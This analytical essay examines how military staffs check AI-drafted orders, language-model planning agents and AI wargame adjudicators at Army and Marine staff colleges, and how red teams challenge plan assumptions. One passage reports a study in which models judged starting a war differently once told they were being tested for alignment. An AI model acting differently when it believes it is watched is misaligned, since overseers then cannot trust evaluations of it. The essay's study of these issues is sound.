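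Sections will rarely have equal loads. Most of the errors the captains list fall to the operations section, so its queue would probably be the longest, and the order is not ready until the slowest section is done. Naming a validator for each field also does not help much if one person validates two of them. If engineers and protection are two of the six sections, the captain who held both jobs in this brigade would have 50 checks instead of 25, and the staff would finish after 4 hours and 10 minutes.

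The Marine Corps planning process has a place for some of this work. According to Marine Corps University's *7-40 Crosswalk*, the staff first reconciles its order internally, then compares it with the orders of higher, adjacent and subordinate commanders before the commander signs. Internal reconciliation would be a natural time to check the cross-section claims, and the comparison with the division's order should expose an invented control measure.

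If a false claim gets past the signature, the next good chance to catch it is the combined arms rehearsal, where leaders go through the operation together. Bell's brigade held one on April 15. *U.S. Army Col. Richard Bell, commander the of 3rd Mobile Brigade* (Veasley, 2026) shows him there refining the scheme of maneuver. An engineer who hears the convoy's arrival time read aloud may well object, but by then the battalions have built their own plans on that time, and each has to revise its plan.

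## Staff college trials: one model and fewer people to check it

The brigade at Fort Polk kept its section chiefs and gave them AI tools. At the US Army Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, instructors and students have gone further and used AI in place of most of the staff. The college teaches mid-career officers, mainly majors, to work in large headquarters. It is a safe place for such trials because a bad estimate there won't get anyone killed, but the trials leave very few people who could notice a bad estimate.

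### Fourteen students against two

In one trial, 14 students carried out a mission analysis with minimal help from AI, and a team of two did the same job with AI agents. The agents were language models, each with standing instructions and a set of documents to work from. Thad Weist, who teaches tactics at the college, and Maj. Skyler Kepley, a student, describe the results in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

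The two students built their agents on Vantage, a data platform made by Palantir. They first considered one agent for each warfighting function, which would have matched how a real staff is organized. They chose three agents because that was simpler, and later added a fourth.

| Agent | What it worked from | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | All the scenario documents, Army doctrine and the commander's guidance | Running estimates for every warfighting function, with facts, assumptions, constraints, tasks, shortfalls and risks |
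| Intelligence | The base order, its intelligence annex and doctrine | Descriptions of the terrain and the enemy, likely targets, gaps in what the staff knows |
| Combined | The output of the Overall and Intelligence agents | A timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and criteria for comparing courses of action |
| Brief | The other agents' products only | The slides for the commander |

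The agents ran on models comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. To avoid bias, Weist and Kepley had another company's model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, write the agents' instructions. Claude therefore influenced what the agents looked for, but it did not check anything they wrote.

### How the risk assessments could disappear

The finished AI brief had no risk assessments. Weist and Kepley blame gaps in the instructions, but the Overall agent's duties did include risks, and they do not say where in the chain the assessments were lost.

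The Overall agent may have listed risks, such as a river flooding, without assessing how likely they were, how much harm they would do or what the unit could do about them. Or it may have produced proper assessments that the Combined agent left out because none of its four products was about risk. Or the assessments may have reached the Brief agent, whose instructions perhaps didn't ask for a risk slide.

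Wherever the gap arose, the later stages were unlikely to fill it. The Intelligence agent had only one annex and the base order, so it could not have supplied the risks to fuel or medical care. The Combined agent only merged what it received. The Brief agent had no access to the original orders, so it could not tell what was missing from its inputs.

People can miss an omission just as easily. A checker who goes through a draft claim by claim won't notice a missing assessment without a separate list of what the brief should contain. In the trial, the other team's brief could serve as that list. A headquarters that uses agents to avoid making a brief by hand won't have a handmade brief to compare against, although a simple program could at least look for the required headings.

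Army doctrine has a better safeguard, which depends on several authors. *ATP 5-19* (2021), the Army's manual on risk management, makes each staff element responsible for including risk in its own running estimate. The manual's sample estimate has risk notes on the terrain, the weather, the enemy and neighboring friendly units.

Suppose six sections each forget the risk assessment one time in five, independently of one another. All six will forget it about once in 15,600 operations. If one agent writes all six estimates, and its instructions have the same one-in-five chance of leaving risk out, all six assessments go missing one time in five. The average number missing is 1.2 in both cases. But with separate authors, the executive officer usually sees a few estimates with a risk assessment and one or two without, and can ask why. (If the sections all copy a template that has no box for risk,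 they lose this advantage too.)

Under the manual, the executive officer also oversees risk management across the staff. Weist and Kepley compare their Combined agent to an executive officer or an operations officer. In a real headquarters, either officer might well have asked about the missing risk assessments.

The omission affects more than one slide. Barton (2025) writes in *MDMP & Risk* that the initial risk estimate, the problem statement (a short account of what makes the mission hard) and the criteria for comparing courses of action should all present nearly the same risks in different forms. In Barton's example, a battalion expects a counterattack within 30 minutes of starting to breach an obstacle, so the staff judges any plan partly by whether it gets a hasty defense in place within that time. A staff that never assessed this risk could choose a plan that takes 45 minutes.

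Barton regards large differences between the three products as a sign that the staff wrote them in isolation. A checker could use this as a quick test, but only if all three exist. Weist and Kepley found the AI brief's problem statement clearer and more concise than the human team's, and a clear problem statement is unlikely to make a reader look for a missing risk estimate.

### One author for every estimate

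A false claim can spread in the same way as an omission. Suppose the base order opens a river crossing at 0600, and the engineer annex moves it to 0900. In a human staff, the artillery officer and the engineer can find the conflict when they compare estimates. The Overall agent has both documents and writes all six estimates. If it puts the wrong time, 0600, in all of them, their agreement is no better evidence than a single estimate.

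Using a single author has some merit. The Overall agent worked from every annex, which few officers have time to read in full, so it might expose contradictions that six people with one annex each would find only at a meeting, or never. This helps only if the agent reports the contradictions instead of quietly resolving them.

*Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes another group at the college that wrote that requirement into its instructions. The group had no intelligence officer, so it used Claude to judge which of five possible plans the enemy was following. The group told the model to cite its sources, and to stop and ask when information was missing or contradictory, though such an instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will do so. The model then updated its assessment as 40 reports arrived during the exercise.

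The students disagreed with part of the model's assessment, giving more weight than it did to enemy bridging equipment on one of the routes. They could have corrected the model at once, but they kept its assessment alongside their own to see which one later reports would support. In its final report, Claude estimated a 60 to 65 percent chance of an attack on a different route and a 30 to 35 percent chance of one on the route with the bridging equipment. Noll and McConnell do not reveal which plan the enemy was following, so it is unclear whether the students' objection was right. The students could object without an intelligence specialist because they had read the same reports as the model.

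The group's next prototype looks much more like a full staff. One instance of Claude acts as chief of staff and passes work to eight others, each acting as a staff section such as intelligence, fires, protection or sustainment. The instructions always call for the sustainment section to check whether a course of action is feasible.

Separate instances with their own instructions are less likely than a single agent to copy sentences from one section's work into another's. But when the sustainment section approves the maneuver section's plan, the model is checking its own work and may well repeat its mistakes. The prototype also assigns risk assessment only to the protection section, so a gap in that section's instructions could remove risk assessment from the whole plan, much as may have happened in Weist and Kepley's trial.

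That trial did include a partial second opinion. The Overall agent wrote an estimate for every warfighting function, presumably including intelligence, and the Intelligence agent also covered intelligence, using fewer documents. Weist and Kepley do not say whether the two disagreed. The Combined agent merged their estimates, so any disagreement could have been lost before a person saw it. An officer could read both versions in a few minutes before the merge, and the points where they differ would be a sensible place to start checking.

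### What the scores measure

The 14 students took about five hours, and the two-person team took two hours. Weist and Kepley rated the AI brief 60 percent equivalent to the human one, and 90 percent when they excluded the slides that relied heavily on visuals. The intelligence section scored 30 percent because the agent could describe terrain and enemy positions in words but couldn't draw the maps.

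If the overall score is an average across slides, the visual slides made up at least a third of the brief, so people would still have had a lot of drawing to do. Newer models would probably do better, and the Pentagon's ChatGPT began with a much more recent model than the ones in this trial.

The scores measure how closely the AI brief matched what the students produced, with 100 percent meaning an exact match, and not how much of it was correct. Suppose the students' brief has 100 claims, ten of them false, and the AI brief matches 90 of the claims, for a score of 90 percent. If the ten differences are the model's corrections of the ten false claims, the AI brief has no errors. If the AI brief instead repeats all ten false claims and gets ten of the true ones wrong, it has 20 errors.

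The scale also penalizes improvements on the students' work, such as the AI's mission statement, which Weist and Kepley thought was better but which was not an exact match. They do not report who gave the scores or how. They also made only one comparison, between two teams, so some of the difference may be due to which students were on each team.

A staff college could measure correctness fairly easily, because the instructors know the scenario. They could write an answer key beforehand and have both briefs graded against it by someone who doesn't know which team wrote which.

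### Seventy person-hours against four

The human team's 14 people worked for five hours, or 70 person-hours, and the AI team's two people worked for two hours, or four person-hours. Checking could therefore take up to 66 person-hours before the saving in labor disappeared. The stages that Weist and Kepley list for the human team add up to five and a half hours, but half an hour of that was rehearsal. Five hours is the fairer figure because the AI team's two hours, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products, seem to have included no rehearsal. They also seem to have included no checking.

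The staff would run out of time before it ran out of person-hours. If the brief is to be ready within the original five hours, the staff has three hours left for checking. In that time, all 14 people could put in 42 person-hours, enough for 504 checks at five minutes each. The two who ran the agents could do 72.

The figure that applies depends on what the headquarters does with the other 12 people. If it gives them different work, it keeps the saving but loses most of its checkers. If it calls them back at the end, they won't have read the order and will have to read some of it before they can make a useful check.

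A headquarters could instead have two officers run the agents for two hours while the other 12 read the order and write short estimates of their own. All 14 would then spend two hours comparing those estimates with the draft. This would take four hours and 56 person-hours, which is one hour and 14 person-hours less than working by hand. The saving is far smaller than 66 person-hours, but the staff would have both a draft and a set of independent estimates to check it against.

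### The answer to critics

Weist and Kepley discuss several objections to their approach. Critics fear automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. They also fear that junior officers will lose skills they no longer practice, and that a well-organized draft will hide disagreements about priorities that a human staff would have argued out.

They accept these worries as legitimate in principle, but answer that people will validate the output, units will train staffs to give AI good instructions, and commanders and staffs will keep oversight. They expect officers freed from routine synthesis to spend more effort on framing the problem and on judgment. They argue that the useful friction will remain if staffs treat AI output with the same skepticism as any other recommendation.

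This describes how staffs ought to behave, but the trial did not test whether they do. Nobody planted errors in the drafts or counted how many the two students found. The friction also came from having 14 people in the room. Even very skeptical officers can't raise an objection based on a bridge report they haven't seen.

A July 2025 game at the Army War College, which teaches more senior officers, gives reason to doubt that human review is enough. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) recount in *AI Command and Staff* that a team of players asked an AI system for a plan early in the game. The plan looked sound but didn't account for limits on resources, and the players needed 30 minutes to realize it. Even then, one of them deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They call their evidence anecdotal,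 and one remark by one player can't show how common automation bias is. But this team did have people reviewing the output, the safeguard Weist and Kepley rely on.

In a November 2025 wargame at the Command and General Staff College, officers validated each of the model's turn reports in 60 to 90 seconds, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026).

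The reply about skills works better for experienced officers than for students. *AI in Military Education*, a November 2026 article by Augier and Porchia, borrows a distinction from medicine between "de-skilling," which is losing an ability, and "never-skilling," which is failing to develop it. A logistics officer who has built sustainment estimates for ten years can probably stop for a while and still recognize a bad one, but a captain who has only edited machine drafts may not know what a good one looks like. Many officers also learn which numbers matter by doing "routine synthesis."

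Two of the college's instructors, Edward Olson and John Yanikov, deal with this by teaching in sequence. In *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), they want students to have a sound foundation in the planning processes before using AI to speed up the work, and to understand their tools well enough to spot hallucinations. This seems right, though it means that the time AI saves in a headquarters depends on officers having practiced planning by hand elsewhere.

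### A corps headquarters run by one officer

The college has also used AI to stand in for the headquarters above the one in training. In a two-week exercise described in Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), 61 students acted as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division during a river crossing. The division needed a corps to send it orders, intelligence and assessments of damage to the enemy. The cell that played the corps had one member, a Medical Service officer who was not an expert in targeting or intelligence collection.

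With a model on Vantage, this officer could keep the whole division staff busy. The model produced daily updates on three divisions, as well as reports of a mass migration in the rear area and enemy rocket systems near the crossing sites. When the exercise put a neighboring division 12 hours behind schedule, the model generated two new intelligence questions about a possible gap between the units.

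Weist, the account's sole author, calls this a multiplier for people who are not subject matter experts. It helps them produce more, but it doesn't help them judge whether the targeting guidance is good. The officer could check the format, the dates and whether the text contradicted itself. Anything deeper needed a fires or intelligence officer, and the cell was using the model because it didn't have one.

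The model also produced far more text to check. Intelligence and executive summaries rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years but averaged 20 with the model. If each page contains ten claims and each claim takes five minutes to check, a three-page summary takes two and a half hours and a 20-page one takes almost 17, more than a one-person cell could do every day. In the article, Weist warns of "voluminous but shallow products" and of officers who accept them uncritically under time pressure.

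The cell then fed the generated summaries back into the system. By the third day, the model was producing an enemy order of march and likely objectives five days ahead. Weist considers this the most significant discovery of the exercise.

For training, this is mostly harmless. The enemy is fictional, so the summaries define what is true, and the model only has to stay consistent with them. A real headquarters that did the same could come to treat a guess as a fact. For example, Monday's generated summary states that enemy artillery has probably moved to the east bank. Tuesday's summary draws on Monday's and drops "probably." On Wednesday, the model bases a five-day forecast on the artillery being there, though nobody has seen it, and a checker who follows the citation finds a document that supports the claim. To prevent this, a headquarters would have to label generated text in its document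 store and accept only field reports as support for a claim.

The model's documents also included the division's own running estimates, briefing slides and plan for collecting information, so an update from "corps" could draw on the division's own view of the enemy. Agreement between the two was therefore weak confirmation, though staff officers would normally trust a higher headquarters.

A brigade can look for invented control measures by comparing its own AI draft with the division's order. If a real division headquarters worked this way, with a non-specialist using a model to produce the order, that check would also be weaker because the brigade would be comparing one machine draft with another.

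### Marines outside their own fields

In the 2024–2025 academic year, the Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students access to a language model tool in four of five planning exercises and watched who used it. The Army's trials instead gave AI a central job and examined what it produced. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), written by a faculty member and a graduate, draws on student surveys and the vendor's usage data.

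Students used the tool most in mission analysis and less as planning went on. Those who kept using it in the later stages reported better answers. Chapa and Cantu suspect that these students were just more persistent, and the students in any case rated the answers themselves.

Students were also more likely to use the tool when they worked outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer was much keener to use it when an exercise made him a sustainment or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students had jobs that matched their expertise. They felt little need for the tool and often found that they already knew what it produced.

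The artillery officer reasonably expected the tool to be better at the basics of an unfamiliar field than at advanced questions in his own. But he was less able to tell when it was wrong about sustainment than about artillery. If a specialist misses one false claim in ten and a newcomer misses one in two, the newcomer's answers would need to contain a fifth as many errors to leave the same number undetected. The model may be that much more accurate on basic questions, but nobody at the college measured this.

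If real staffs behave like these students, AI drafts will be most common in the sections least able to check them. A brigade whose logistics officer is away or new would have the strongest motive to let a model write the sustainment estimate. The specialists who could find its errors would be writing their own estimates and might never open the draft.

Students often discussed questions with one another instead of using the tool at all. Chapa and Cantu see this as a barrier to adoption and want planning teams to change how they work. For checking, it is at least partly a good sign, because a logistics planner who asks the engineer about a bridge gets an answer from someone with different information, who may also mention the bypass.

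Their proposed remedy could still be useful. They recommend prompt templates for comparing planners' own analysis with the model's, and fixed checkpoints at mission analysis, course of action comparison and risk assessment. A checkpoint for risk might have exposed the gap in the Army's AI brief. If planners finished their own analysis first, specialists would regularly read what the model writes about their field. Few of them chose to do so when the tool was optional.

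## Wargaming with an AI adjudicator: what a rerun can and cannot show

A section officer checks a draft by comparing it with what the section knows. In a wargame, the staff plays the plan through turn by turn and finds errors where two parts of the plan conflict. Officers at the Command and General Staff College have tried letting a language model decide the outcome of each turn. This makes wargames much faster, but it leaves open who checks the model's rulings.

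### What a wargame tests and what it takes as given

A turn consists of a friendly action, an enemy reaction and a friendly counteraction. Marine Corps University's *COA War Game Process* explains that the friendly side moves twice because the purpose is to validate and refine the friendly plan. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* sets out the roles in an Army staff. The operations officer plays the friendly commander, and the intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries to win. The other sections work out whether they could support each move, and the executive officer acts as a neutral controller.

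Suppose a drafted plan sends a battalion across a river at 0600 behind 30 minutes of artillery smoke, with a fuel convoy due at 0900. In the wargame, the operations officer moves the battalion, and the intelligence officer, playing the enemy, shells the crossing site and blocks the convoy's road. The operations officer then requests more smoke and reroutes the convoy. The fires officer finds that the crossing needs 50 minutes of smoke and the guns have only enough for 30. The logistics officer finds that the longer road delays the fuel until 1030, half an hour after the lead company's tanks run dry. Every figure in the draft may have been correct for the plan as written, so a line-by-line check could have passed it.

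The game is a much weaker test of its starting figures, which come from the running estimates. If the intelligence estimate lists two enemy artillery batteries within range and there are really six, the officer playing the enemy, whose section normally wrote the estimate, will play with only two.

Before play begins, the staff reviews whether its assumptions are still valid and necessary. Someone could ask for a new reconnaissance report then, but an assumption that nobody wrote down will not come up. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lists staff estimates as an input to the wargame and refined estimates as a result. Play can refine the estimate of how much smoke the crossing needs, but it can't reveal four missing batteries. A red team's job is to question the assumptions themselves.

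Staffs also play too few turns. Appleget and colleagues write that a combatant command's plan gets one wargame at best, which pits the commander's favorite course of action against the enemy's most likely one. According to a U.S. Army article, the service teaches no standard wargame, so staffs make up their own rules. In a vignette from the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *How to Master Wargaming* (2020), a battalion takes its objective with heavy losses, and its commander asks for "realistic adjudication of a thinking enemy" next time. A fast adjudicator would at least let staffs play more turns.

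### The college's adjudicator and its two prompts

*Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, February 2026) describes a wargaming trial by Maj. Braxton Musgrove with Weist and Kepley, who also ran the college's mission analysis trial. Their model was of the same class as the one in the mission analysis trial and could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. They instructed it to act as an impartial adjudicator and analyst. Its library held Army manuals, the operation order, and handbooks on friendly and enemy capabilities, mostly converted into structured records that the model could search more easily than whole files.

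For the first course of action, the officers wrote a detailed prompt listing every friendly action by warfighting function. The rulings consistently favored the friendly side, and the officers often had to step in. For the second course of action, they ran two agents in parallel, one with the same detailed prompt and the other with only the main effort and the key tasks. They found the second agent's rulings "far more realistic."

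Weist and colleagues conclude that too much detail kept the model from weighing all the factors. Another explanation is that the detailed prompt was one-sided. It described friendly artillery, aircraft and maneuver at length but left the model to work out the enemy's response. If so, the remedy would be to describe the enemy's actions just as fully. Testing a third agent with a long prompt covering both sides could have distinguished between these explanations.

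Running both agents on the same course of action was good practice, because it ruled out differences between plans as an explanation for the result. But the officers themselves judged what was realistic. They published no scores and do not report that anyone rated the rulings without knowing which prompt had produced them.

Other research makes it very plausible that the wording mattered. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter a model's advice. For most of the models they studied, rewording could have more effect than the randomness built into the model's output.

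Newer models are sensitive to framing too. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to start a war under varying forecasts of success, support and cost. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the overall average from about 21 to 7, and every model's average fell. The 20 included GPT-5.6 Terra, which was due to join the Pentagon's platform. The study measured willingness to start a war rather than estimates of losses, so the size of this effect may not carry over to adjudication, but a staff should test whether the AI adjudicator's rulings change when the prompt mentions that the game is only an exercise.

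The objectives in the prompt also affect how a model plays. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, describes a 2026 experiment in which models playing two nuclear-armed states kept finding ways to avoid escalation. They used nuclear weapons after the experimenters gave one side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. An AI-played enemy may therefore be cautious or reckless because of one line a staff officer typed in the prompt.

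### The disputed third turn

In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to fix a defending force of more than five companies, meaning hold it in place so it could not fight elsewhere. The model ruled that the battalion would keep 75 percent of its combat power and the enemy 40 percent. If both sides began at full strength with companies of equal power, the battalion lost the equivalent of three quarters of a company and the enemy lost at least three companies. The staff thought this was too optimistic.

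When the officers asked the model for its reasoning, its output listed the effects that doctrine gives for the artillery, attack aviation and close air support (aircraft striking enemy troops near friendly ones) behind the attack. This support was fully available in the scenario. The officers then reran the turn with weaker support. The last column of this table is hypothetical.

| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly combat power left, per the model | True figure if the model is always 20 points too high |
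|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% | 55% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% | 50% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% | 45% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% | 35% |

Weist and colleagues conclude that the model's logic was sound and that it had exposed a hidden assumption. They think the planners had assumed, without noticing, that the supporting fires would have little effect.

The reruns do support part of this. The battalion lost more when it had less support, and it lost most when both artillery and air support were weak, as one would expect. The reruns are better evidence for the model's explanation than the explanation itself, since a model can produce a plausible reason for almost any number. They also gave the staff a specific question to discuss, which was whether the artillery and aircraft would be as effective as the tables indicate.

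The reruns don't show that 75 percent is right. Each used the same model and, as far as the officers report, the same tables. If those tables understated friendly losses by 20 points in every case, the model would have given the same four answers. The reruns test how the answer changes with the inputs, which a constant error does not affect.

The evidence for the hidden assumption is also thin. The officers do not report that anyone wrote down an expected figure before seeing the model's. If the planners had written 55 percent, the last rerun would have matched their estimate and made the explanation convincing. Even then, they might have had good reasons to expect little from the support. Aircraft get diverted, clouds hide targets and air defenses keep pilots at a distance, and the scenario may not have included any of these.

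Showing that a model read a table correctly does not show that the table is right, and the tables may deserve some suspicion too. The Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?*, written about 2014 doctrine, criticizes a calculator that the college developed in 2012. The calculator estimated losses from force ratios, although historical analysis had found no correlation between force ratios and casualty rates. Weist and colleagues do not identify their tables, so theirs may be better.

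The officers also treated similar results in opposite ways. They trusted their own judgment and blamed the prompt when the detailed prompt favored the friendly side, but when the third-turn ruling did so, they accepted the model's reasoning and decided that they had misjudged the situation. They present that ruling as an example of how well the model does with simple instructions, but do not specify which prompt produced it.

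Williams, Joyce and colleagues report in Small Wars Journal that in a second wargame at the college, on November 12, 2025, officers had to correct optimistic estimates of losses and raise the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated enemy missile salvos. Earlier versions of their system had shown an "unacceptable" bias toward the friendly side. A staff that gets a surprisingly favorable ruling should therefore suspect this bias first.

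### How often an adjudicator contradicts itself

The officers do not report rerunning the third turn unchanged. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 5-point gap between 75 and 70 percent came from the weaker air support rather than chance. The 20-point drop to 55 percent is less likely to be chance.

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured this kind of noise in an exercise about AI agents that broke into a company's servers. A player proposes an action and states its odds of success, the adjudicator sets a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die decides the outcome. Epstein kept 378 actions and their die rolls fixed, so that only the adjudicator could change an outcome. In one case the player claimed a 60 percent chance and the roll was 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll got a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro,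 ruling freely, set a target of 12 and gave no bonus, so the action failed.

Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each ruled on the same actions more than once:

| How the model ruled | Outcomes Opus 5 changed on a rerun | Outcomes Gemini 3.1 Pro changed on a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a target from the rulebook | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Setting the target itself | 15.9% | 13.5% |

Rules made the adjudicators more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. The rulebook calculated its target from the player's own claim, so an overconfident player got an easy target every time. A staff that gives its model doctrinal tables may also get consistent rulings whether or not the tables are any good. Epstein had no correct answers or human rulings to compare the adjudicators' rulings with, and the exercise had scripted players and only nine games. The percentages may be quite different for battalion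 combat.

Totals can hide these changes. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but because the reversals went in both directions, the number of successes rose by only eight. A staff that checks only whether its model grants too many successes overall could miss that the wrong attacks are succeeding.

The models did not help identify doubtful rulings. In 1,511 individual rulings, no panel member's confidence fell low enough to count as "not sure," and wide disagreement within the panel did not show which of its rulings differed from the rulebook's. The templates in the college's November wargame asked for confidence levels such as "High (75–100%)." On this evidence, officers should not use such labels to decide what to check.

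Epstein also recommends counting how many rulings a conclusion depends on. One finding of the exercise depended on 15 rulings, and its frequency changed every time the same model redid them. Another depended on 190 rulings and changed in only one game of one rerun. The hidden assumption at the staff college depends on one turn, played four times.

### Fuel, distances and missile tables

The November wargame produced a better example of a model catching an error. In the sixth turn, the model identified a fuel shortfall at a staging base that the sustainment planners had missed. Williams and colleagues attribute this to its tracking of consumption across contested sea routes. The planners could confirm a shortfall like this by adding up deliveries and consumption themselves, without trusting the model.

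Worman and Rooney (2025), wargaming researchers at the RAND Corporation, make much the same distinction. They think AI can help where people have clear measures and can cross-check the results with other tools. Where it replaces human judgment, for instance by impersonating an enemy leader, they warn of a "mirage of knowledge." The National Security Institute at George Mason University tried such an impersonation in November 2025, to see whether an off-the-shelf system could credibly play the adversary against NATO defense attachés in an invented Arctic crisis (National Security Institute, *Playing the Adversary*, 2026). Experienced players can judge whether an opponent's moves seem credible, but a real adversary might still act differently.

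*Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a weeklong Army War College game in May 2025 that used Donovan, an AI system sold by Scale AI. When asked for movement times, Donovan guessed from its data instead of calculating them. It also reasoned poorly about geography and could not reliably recall earlier rounds of work. An adjudicator with these faults is bad at finding timing errors, which are among the main things a wargame should expose.

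These faults may not apply to current tools. Donovan was running on GPT-4o in July 2025, which is now an old model, and a newer model that can run code can calculate a march time exactly. A headquarters can easily test whether its own tool does so by giving it ten routes with known answers. The college's November group worked around weak spatial reasoning by using a lettered and numbered grid, so that the model could refer to a unit's square.

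A model may also fail to raise considerations that its inputs leave out. In a July 2025 exercise on a Chinese cyberattack, students at the War College wrote policy proposals that never mentioned Taiwan. The scenario didn't mention it either, and Donovan did not bring it up. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such systems cannot, by design, reason about the unforeseen. One omission by one older model can't establish that, and a newer model might well mention Taiwan unprompted. But the example shows that a missing consideration can go unnoticed even when a model is used.

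Speed does not correct wrong inputs either. The November groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while staffs working by hand managed one or two. Williams and colleagues suggest that the simulated repetitions within each turn made the nine turns equivalent to 900. Suppose a table gives each missile a 20 percent chance of hitting when the true chance is 30 percent. A salvo of 100 then averages 20 hits in the game and 30 in reality. Nine hundred repetitions would measure the game's average very precisely but would not bring it closer to 30.

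The extra output also has to fit into the officers' checking time. Each turn generated 100 to 200 data points, and the officers validated them in at most 90 seconds, which is less than a second per data point even at the low end. The officers must have concentrated on a few figures that looked wrong, which would do little to catch an error that looked plausible.

### What an independent test would need

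An independent test of the 75 percent would need judgment or data that could be wrong in different ways from the model and its tables. The easiest source is a human adjudicator who has not seen the model's ruling. Epstein describes a method from professional wargaming in which participants each estimate the odds alone, reveal them together and take the median. Three officers from outside the planning team could do this for the third turn in a few minutes, giving percentages of combat power instead of odds. They should also write down how effective they expect the artillery and aircraft to be, so that the staff can see whether a disagreement comes from that assumption. Officers trained on the same tables may still share the tables' errors.

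A separate combat model takes more preparation. In Johns Hopkins APL's GenWar Sim, players describe their moves to a language model in ordinary words, and an established simulation, AFSIM, calculates the results with physics-based models. According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force's WarMatrix also uses physics-based simulation to inform adjudication, but people still make the judgments. With either system, a staff could compare the losses the simulation calculates with those from a language model. The comparison would show nothing new if the simulation used the same doctrinal loss rates.

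Historical data can test the tables. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) illustrates such a test by comparing two combat models with daily strength records from the battles of Kursk and Iwo Jima. One is Lanchester's square law, in which each side loses strength at a rate proportional to the number of enemies firing at it. Its error exceeded 7 percent early in the fighting, while that of the paper's new model stayed below 0.5 percent. A close fit is weaker evidence if the model was adjusted to the same battle, so a fair test needs battles that were not used to build the model.

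For the third turn, a staff college could collect records of 20 past attacks in which a battalion with air and artillery support faced a larger defender. If the attacker kept three quarters of its strength in only two of them, 75 percent would look optimistic for a typical attack, but possible. Collecting the records would take far longer than the wargame, but the college could reuse them every year.

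Another company's language model could rule on the turn within minutes. In Epstein's exercise, when the models set their own targets, replacing Opus with Gemini changed 17.5 percent of outcomes, but about 14.7 percent would have changed through the models' own inconsistency alone. A staff would therefore have to run each model several times to tell a real disagreement from noise. If both models read the same tables, they could agree on 75 percent because of those tables.

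## Central Command's red team and the decline of standing red teams

US Central Command, or CENTCOM, runs American military operations in the Middle East and Central Asia. In 2013 its plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that the Syrian government would soon fall. The command's own red team challenged both assumptions. The planners acknowledged that the team might be right, but the plans did not change.

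CENTCOM set up its red team in April 2006 on the orders of Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, according to a Foreign Policy article quoted by the blog Red Teams. Its charter was to give the commander and staff other viewpoints, challenge common assumptions and anticipate unintended consequences. Mideast Shuffle's *The U.S. Military Mainstreams Hezbollah and Hamas* (2010) describes how, in 2010, the team questioned the US policy of isolating Hezbollah and Hamas and suggested drawing both into mainstream politics.

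### Why the plans stayed the same

Gerber (2026), who served on Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013, describes its work in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* The plan for Afghanistan depended on local forces protecting the government after the NATO-led mission ended, and the red team argued that they might not be able to. The plan for Syria depended on the civil war bringing down President Bashar al-Assad, and the team argued that he could last longer than expected.

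According to Gerber, the planners had no clear process for writing a formal contingency plan unless someone ordered one. They also had no incentive to complicate work that was already complex, and no rule required them to show the alternatives to decision-makers. The commander who could order a plan for a Syria in which Assad survived might therefore never hear that anyone thought it necessary.

Assad stayed in power until December 2024, so the team was right about Syria. Afghanistan is harder to score because "might not be capable" gives no date or probability, and the government fell to the Taliban in August 2021, more than six years after the NATO-led mission ended. Gerber also chose these two examples and does not report how many of the team's other challenges were mistaken. If a red team wrote forecasts such as "30 percent chance that Assad falls within a year", its command could track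 how accurate they were.

A wargame would probably not have exposed either assumption. Gerber distinguishes wargames, which test how a plan would fare against an adversary's actions, from red teams, which test the plan's assumptions and logic. In a wargame of the Afghan plan, the Afghan brigades would have kept fighting for as long as the rules required, whether a person or an AI adjudicated.

### Delay, friction and findings that nobody has to answer

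Planners with a deadline reasonably ask whether they have time to stop and question their assumptions. Gerber replies that they lose far more time if they find a bad assumption during an operation, when correcting it can take months or years. This is convincing for a command like CENTCOM, which revises its war plans repeatedly, but less so for the brigade at Fort Polk, which had about ten hours left after the first draft of an order.

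Gerber would give permanent red teams to commands that plan continuously for major wars, such as those for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Africa Command or Space Command might need only outside reviewers at major exercises or plan updates. Ordinary planners would get some training in testing assumptions, perhaps as little as two hours.

Another worry is that constant criticism makes it harder for a planning team to cooperate. Gerber thinks this confuses legitimate challenge with sabotage, because the red team's job is to make sure the commander's confidence has a sound basis. That argument may not persuade a planner whose work has just been criticized. Gerber saw commanders and planners struggle with uncomfortable analysis even when they recognized it was valid.

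The objection that fits CENTCOM best is that red teams find problems but nothing changes. Gerber blames the system around the team and proposes copying a rule from the intelligence agencies. By Gerber's account, the 2015 revision of Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to identify their core assumptions, present credible alternatives and document why they set those alternatives aside. Applied to military plans, the rule would require the red team to present its findings to the commander and the planners to explain in writing why they rejected any of them.

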